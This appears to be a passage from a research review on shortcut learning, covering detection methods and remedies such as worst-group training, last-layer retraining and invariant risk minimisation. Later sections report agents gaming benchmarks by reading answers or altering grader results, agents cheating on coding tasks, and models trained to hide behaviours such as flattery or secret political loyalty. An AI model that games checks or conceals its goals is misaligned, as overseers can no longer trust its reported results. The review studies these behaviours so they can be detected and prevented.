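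On the sentence-pair task that produced the word-overlap shortcut, the search selected ten patterns. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it was strongly associated with a label. So a network does not use every pattern in its data, and a search of the data alone would have flagged patterns that the models did not use.

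In a collection of online comments, the search found words for six of the eight identity groups, such as religions and ethnicities, that people had marked by hand. It had not been told to look for these groups, and it missed "male" and "female". Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier work had established their shortcuts, so the main result rediscovers known patterns. The method also can't find patterns of topic or style that a short program cannot express.

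Some researchers study language and image models with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. People can then look at what activates each component. *Position* (2025) argues that this is especially useful for discovering unknown patterns, because nobody has to name a concept beforehand. In *BlueGlass* (2025), one component responded to hands and was often active when an object detector reported a knife or a phone that was missing or unclear. This suggests that the detector was using hands as a shortcut, but the evidence is weaker than in the Ferrari test, where researchers changed the picture and observed the result. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) warns that sparse autoencoders often fail on shifted data and that finding spurious correlations remains a significant challenge.

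Most detection rates are measured on patterns that researchers planted. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) examines classifiers that use both images and text, and looks for answers that depend unusually heavily on one of the two. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) covers classifiers of measurements taken over time. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have a hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to confess it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

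| Study | Target | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Which Modality Decides?* | Shortcuts in images | 100% | None |
| *Which Modality Decides?* | Shortcuts in text, strict setting | 73.8% | None |
| *Which Modality Decides?* | Shortcuts in text, looser setting | 81.0% | 4.4% and 6.7% on two datasets |
| *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection* | Shortcuts in time series | 79% | None |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Hidden behaviour, conversation only | 35.5% | Not reported |
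| Sheshadri and colleagues | Hidden behaviour, best extra tool | 58.0% | Not reported |

When shortcuts are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. If 1 answer in 100 depended on a shortcut, and a method caught 81% of those answers but wrongly flagged 4.4% of the rest, only about one in six of its flags would be correct.

The agent in *AuditBench* also had the advantage of knowing that each model had a hidden behaviour. Its best tool used a second model to write varied openings, which the target continued as plain text. Sparse autoencoders helped little, which counts against the hopes for them. However, a behaviour that researchers train in deliberately may differ from a shortcut that a network learns by itself.

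*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) shows that an automated auditor can report a hidden quirk in a model that has none. The auditor read the answers of an ordinary Llama model and had to describe its quirk or conclude that it had none. When the prompt forbade the model from denying that it had a goal, the auditor correctly found no quirk in only 8% of trials. With two other prompts, it did so about half the time. Its false reports typically described a goal of keeping users engaged, which the model had made up.

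### What people could have known

Most known unexpected behaviours were of a foreseeable kind, because the loss or reward allowed the network to score well without following the intended rule. But the same is true of nearly every network, including the many that work well, so developers can't use this to identify which networks to distrust.

Some surprises could have been foreseen in detail because the relation was plain in the data or followed from the objective. Anyone who checked the data could have found the tags on the horse pictures, the position of the coin and the different pneumonia rates at two hospitals. The behaviour with ciphers could have been predicted from the public objective using only Bayes' rule.

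In other cases, the details depended on a search or on chance. A developer might have expected a reward for playfulness to encourage some verbal habit, but probably would not have predicted mentions of goblins. Retraining with different seeds can show the range of rules a network might learn, though not which one the next run will produce.

Patterns that people cannot see, such as the faint deer pattern or the signs of sex in the retina, are the best candidates for surprises that nobody could have foreseen. But once researchers have found one such pattern, they can anticipate others of the same kind. After Ilyas and colleagues described fragile patterns in photographs, Mouton and colleagues knew to look for them in medical scans.

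However, knowing about a pattern does not remove it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five high-quality reward models. The models still had biases related to length, overconfidence and agreement with the user, all of which earlier researchers had described and tried to correct. Fein and colleagues also found two new biases, related to the writing style of particular models and the order of the answers.

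## What successful and failed remedies show about the cause

If a network relies on backgrounds because they predict the label, different data should change its behaviour. If training favours easy patterns, someone may have to change how the network learns. If the examples fit several rules, more information should help, and if the objective is faulty, it needs to be improved. Researchers have tried all of these remedies, so the results test the explanations. The tests are imperfect because a remedy can work without removing the original cause, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin.

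Ilyas and colleagues changed only the training images, and models trained on the resulting "robustified" dataset gained part of the robustness that adversarial training provides. The data therefore explained part of the models' vulnerability to adversarial examples.

### Making rare cases count

In Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land or water, the background matches the bird in 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures. A network that used only the background would classify 95% of them correctly, but would be wrong about every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 pictures, or 1.2% of the training set.

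Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replaced the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

choose w to minimise the largest L_g(w) over all groups g

Here L_g is the average loss on group g. The background-only network has an error rate of 5% by the old measure and 100% by the new one. During training, the method gives each group a weight, increases the weight of groups with a high loss, and scales each step by the weight of the example's group.

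With standard settings, the new objective raised test accuracy on the worst group from 60.0% to 76.9% on Waterbirds. It made no difference on CelebA, a set of portraits where the task is to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people are men. The networks had memorised nearly every training picture, including the rare ones, so the loss was close to zero in every group, which left little for the objective to correct. The researchers then limited memorisation by penalising large weights or stopping training early. The table shows test accuracy on the worst group after they tuned each method. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and those with words such as "never" are often contradictions.

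| Dataset | Ordinary training | Groups sampled equally | Worst-group objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

The training set therefore contained enough information to learn to recognise the birds, but ordinary training used it poorly. Minimax-regret training works similarly, by letting rare game levels determine the outcome. The failure on CelebA with standard settings also supports the earlier evidence that shortcuts last longest when a network can memorise the exceptions.

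These results do not distinguish the first view from the second, because a learner that minimised average loss perfectly would also use the background. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97.0% to 93.5% under the new objective, which suggests that the background had helped the model classify pictures like those it was trained on.

### The network had already learned the birds

A network can fail on waterbirds on land because it gives the background too much weight, even if it has learned what the birds look like. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested trained networks on pictures of the birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on the usual Waterbirds pictures scored 73.8% on its worst group with the original backgrounds and 93.7% with grey ones. Another, trained without any mismatched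 pictures, such as waterbirds on land, scored 38.4% and 94%. A network trained on grey backgrounds from the start scored 95.5%, so the other two had learned the birds almost as well.

Kirichenko and colleagues replaced only the network's last layer, training the new one on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, about as high as with the worst-group objective.

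These networks had first trained on ImageNet, where they might have learned about birds. But the researchers got similar results without this pretraining, using stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten digit above a second picture. The second picture always indicated the right class. When the digit also indicated the right class in 95% or 99% of training images, a simple classifier could recover the second picture's class from the network's features almost as accurately as if the images had never included a digit. When the digit indicated the right class in every training image, the network scored 0% on images where the digit and second picture indicated different classes. The simple classifier still did well if the second picture showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but much less well if it showed a car or truck.

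The second view should therefore be narrower than Shah and colleagues' results suggested. Networks often learn the harder feature but give it too little weight, and they seem to miss it only when the easy feature predicts the label perfectly and the other is much harder to learn. They still prefer the easy feature. When a digit predicted the label correctly 95% or 99% of the time and a second picture always did, a learner that followed the statistics would have ignored the digit. The networks still used it, since they did better when the researchers blacked it out.

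The XOR proof showed how a shortcut can get a head start in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reports the same for another simplified model when the misleading feature is strong enough and common enough.

Retraining only the last layer does not always fix the problem. A network trained on ImageNet chose shape over texture in 21.4% of pictures where the two conflicted. Training a new last layer on pictures with their normal texture removed raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%. Much of the preference for texture must therefore lie in the earlier layers. According to *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026), one reason last-layer retraining can fall short is that a single feature may mix information about the object and its surroundings. The paper traces much of this mixing to a layer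 that averages over all positions in the picture, and proposes selecting positions before averaging.

### Learning from several sources

On the third view, the remedy is information that distinguishes the intended rule from the others. Designers may already have some of this information but not use it. Suppose 80% of cows in photographs from one country stand on grass, and 90% in photographs from another. Engineers usually shuffle the two collections together, which hides how the link between cows and grass varies between countries.

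Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed keeping the sources separate and looking for features that call for the same classifier in each. Assume that camels stand on sand equally often, and that an animal's shape is right 90% of the time in both countries. The best weight for the background is then ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first country and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second, while the best weight for shape is 2.20 in both. No single classifier that uses the background can be optimal in both countries. In practice, the method adds a penalty to the loss L_e of each source e:

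Σ_e [ L_e(f) + λ × (slope of L_e(c × f) at c = 1)² ]

The slope shows whether scaling all the network's outputs f by a slightly larger or smaller number c would lower the loss in that source. It is zero if the network is already as confident as it should be there, and λ sets how much weight the slope gets.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on coloured digits. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, but some labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape predicted the label only 75% of the time. Colour predicted it 80% of the time in one training source, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. Ordinary training scored 17.1% on the test, the new method scored 66.9%, and a network given only grey digits scored 73.0%. The ordinary network relied on colour because colour was the better guide in its training data. Detecting that colour was unreliable required information about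 the sources.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) soon proved limits on the method. If data are unlimited and are a linear mixture of the features, the method finds the right classifier when there are more training sources than features whose relation to the label varies between sources. Otherwise, it relies on some of those varying features. The coloured digits meet this condition, with two training sources and one varying feature. X-rays from five hospitals may not, because they could differ in their metal tokens, scanners, contrast, positioning and much else.

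Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, for non-linear data, some network nearly satisfies the objective and behaves almost perfectly on the training sources, but behaves like an ordinary network once conditions differ enough. If the misleading relations reverse, its accuracy falls almost to zero. The theorem shows only that such a network exists, so training might still find a better one.

### Ordinary training is hard to beat

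*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight methods designed to help networks generalise to new sources. It used seven image collections, each drawn from several sources, and tested each of 45,900 networks on a source left out of its training. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, invariant risk minimisation 66.0% and the best method 67.2%.

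The choice of settings mattered more than the choice of method. On coloured digits, averaged over three test conditions, invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0% when the researchers chose settings using the training sources. When they used pictures from the test source instead, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. The advantage of invariant risk minimisation depended on having examples of the new conditions, which a designer who does not expect the change would not have. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) likewise reports that it had almost no advantage over ordinary training on the reversed colours, 21.5% against 21.1%, though the paper's own method reached 59.9%.

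Later comparisons have reached similar results. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) lists several studies, up to 2025, that found ordinary training on the pooled data hard to beat. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran ordinary training and CORAL, a method that makes the statistics of a network's features match across sources. On photographs of wild animals from different locations, CORAL scored 41.6% and ordinary training 49.0%, although CORAL is 1.5 points ahead in the standard published figures. Small advantages in published comparisons are evidently not reliable.

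Information about sources may still be useful despite these failures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every collection except the coloured digits, the sources probably differ in how the pictures look, not in which label is right for a picture. A method designed to find unstable correlations may therefore have little to find there. The failures are compatible with the third view, since a few sources may not contain enough information to rule out the wrong rules, but they are only weak evidence for it.

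### Learning two rules and asking which one is right

Better evidence for the third view comes from a method that adds very little information, but exactly the kind that is missing. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, gave one network two output layers, or heads, and trained it as follows:

1. Both heads learn to label the training examples correctly.
2. On unlabelled pictures from the new conditions, training makes the two heads' answers as close to statistically independent as possible.
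3. A person labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the researchers keep the head that gets more of them right.

Simply rewarding disagreement in the second step would not work, because one head could use the same feature as the other and give the opposite answer.

The researchers removed every mismatched picture from the Waterbirds training set, so that bird and background predicted the label equally well. Two networks trained separately and combined scored 34.8% on the worst group. Using a few labels to choose the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%, so neither had learned to rely on the bird. The two-headed network, using the same labels, scored 82.4%. With four labels, it did better than last-layer retraining did with 128.

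Explaining this result requires both the second and third views. Two rules fitted the training data, and a few labels were enough to choose between them once the network had learned both. But separate training runs did not produce the second rule, so relying on chance differences between runs would not have found it. The method also scored over 75% at recognising cars and trucks shown below a digit that had always predicted the label in training, where other methods did no better than guessing. A network can evidently learn the harder feature in that case if training requires it to.

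Lee and colleagues report weaker results on the ordinary version of CelebA, with 55.0% accuracy on the worst group. JTT, a method that tries to identify the rare examples during training, reached 81.1%, though its developers used group labels to choose its settings.

### Repairing the score

If the objective is at fault, changing what earns a high score should change what agents do. A first step is to check how easily agents can earn the score without doing the work. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, used a coding agent to search ten popular agent benchmarks for flaws that allow this. It found 219, and its exploits got nearly perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task. In some benchmarks, the agent being tested shared a workspace with the grader. In others, it could access the answers or alter results that the grader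 relied on.

A second coding agent then repaired the benchmarks. The first round of repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but a new search found others. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four, repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share from nearly 100% to under 10%, and to zero on two of them. The repairs failed where the basic design was unsound, for example where the agent and the grader ran in the same process. Wang and colleagues argue that such benchmarks need a redesign.

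A result of zero means only that this search found nothing more. The audit also measured what an agent could exploit when told to, not what agents do unprompted. Closing a loophole leaves the task as hard as before, and in Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark, agents cheated more when honest work took longer.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, provides evidence about training. The team filtered out coding tasks with unclear instructions or tests that did not match the instructions, and monitored how agents reached their solutions. On three sets of software tasks, the rate of successes that involved cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while honest successes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both figures are shares of all tasks, the total success rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, and a developer who looked only at the total would have thought the repair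 made the model worse.

This is good evidence for the fourth view, because agents did more honest work when cheating was no longer rewarded. The evidence is imperfect because the filter changed the training tasks as well as the scoring, and a monitor counts only the cheating it detects.

The Qwen team argue that no single check can be easy to run at scale, faithful to what users want and hard to game all at once. Automatic tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to game, but cover only a small part of what users want. A language model acting as judge can assess more of this, but a stronger model may learn to exploit it. Human experts are faithful and hard to fool, but cannot review millions of attempts. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) also concludes that any single learned check is open to attack, so developers must defend it or combine it with others.

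*The Verification Horizon* goes further, citing Skalse and colleagues to claim that sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective inevitably leads to reward hacking. Their theorem does not support this claim, because a model trained on a hackable reward will not necessarily hack it. The evidence from both studies fits the more modest conclusion that developers must keep improving their checks as models improve.

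### What designers must know in advance

Most of these remedies work only if someone already knows a good deal about the problem.

| Remedy | What designers need |
|---|---|
| Worst-group objective | The misleading feature, recorded for every training example |
| Last-layer retraining | The misleading feature, and a small set of examples balanced for it |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Enough sources between which the misleading feature varies |
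| Learning two rules | Unlabelled examples that separate the rules, and a few correct labels |
| Repairing a benchmark | An idea of how agents might cheat |
| Monitoring agents | A way to recognise illegitimate behaviour |

Some methods train without labels for the misleading feature, but their developers still use those labels to choose the settings. Lee and colleagues found that JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.7% when its settings were chosen for worst-group accuracy and 62.5% when they were chosen for average accuracy. On CelebA, it fell from 81.1% to 40.6%. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) also picks the best version of every method by worst-group accuracy. Such scores show how well a method removes a shortcut that somebody has already found.

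Learning two rules requires less foresight, because nobody has to name the pattern. But the method works only if the pattern fails in the new pictures, so it would miss a shortcut that holds at both the old and new hospitals. The benchmark audit searched for eight classes of flaw, all drawn from past incidents. The Qwen team removed leaked solutions from their training environments and cut off internet access where tasks did not need it, but still found agents looking up existing solutions. They concluded that people cannot anticipate every such behaviour.

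Random assignment can break a link that nobody has noticed. Dietterich's students could not have balanced their insect photographs for bubbles, because nobody knew that the bubbles mattered. Photographing the insects in random order, instead of one class at a time, would still have broken most of the link between bubbles and class. Only people who collect their own data can do this, and it cannot help when the misleading relation exists in the world, such as the one between polar bears and snow.
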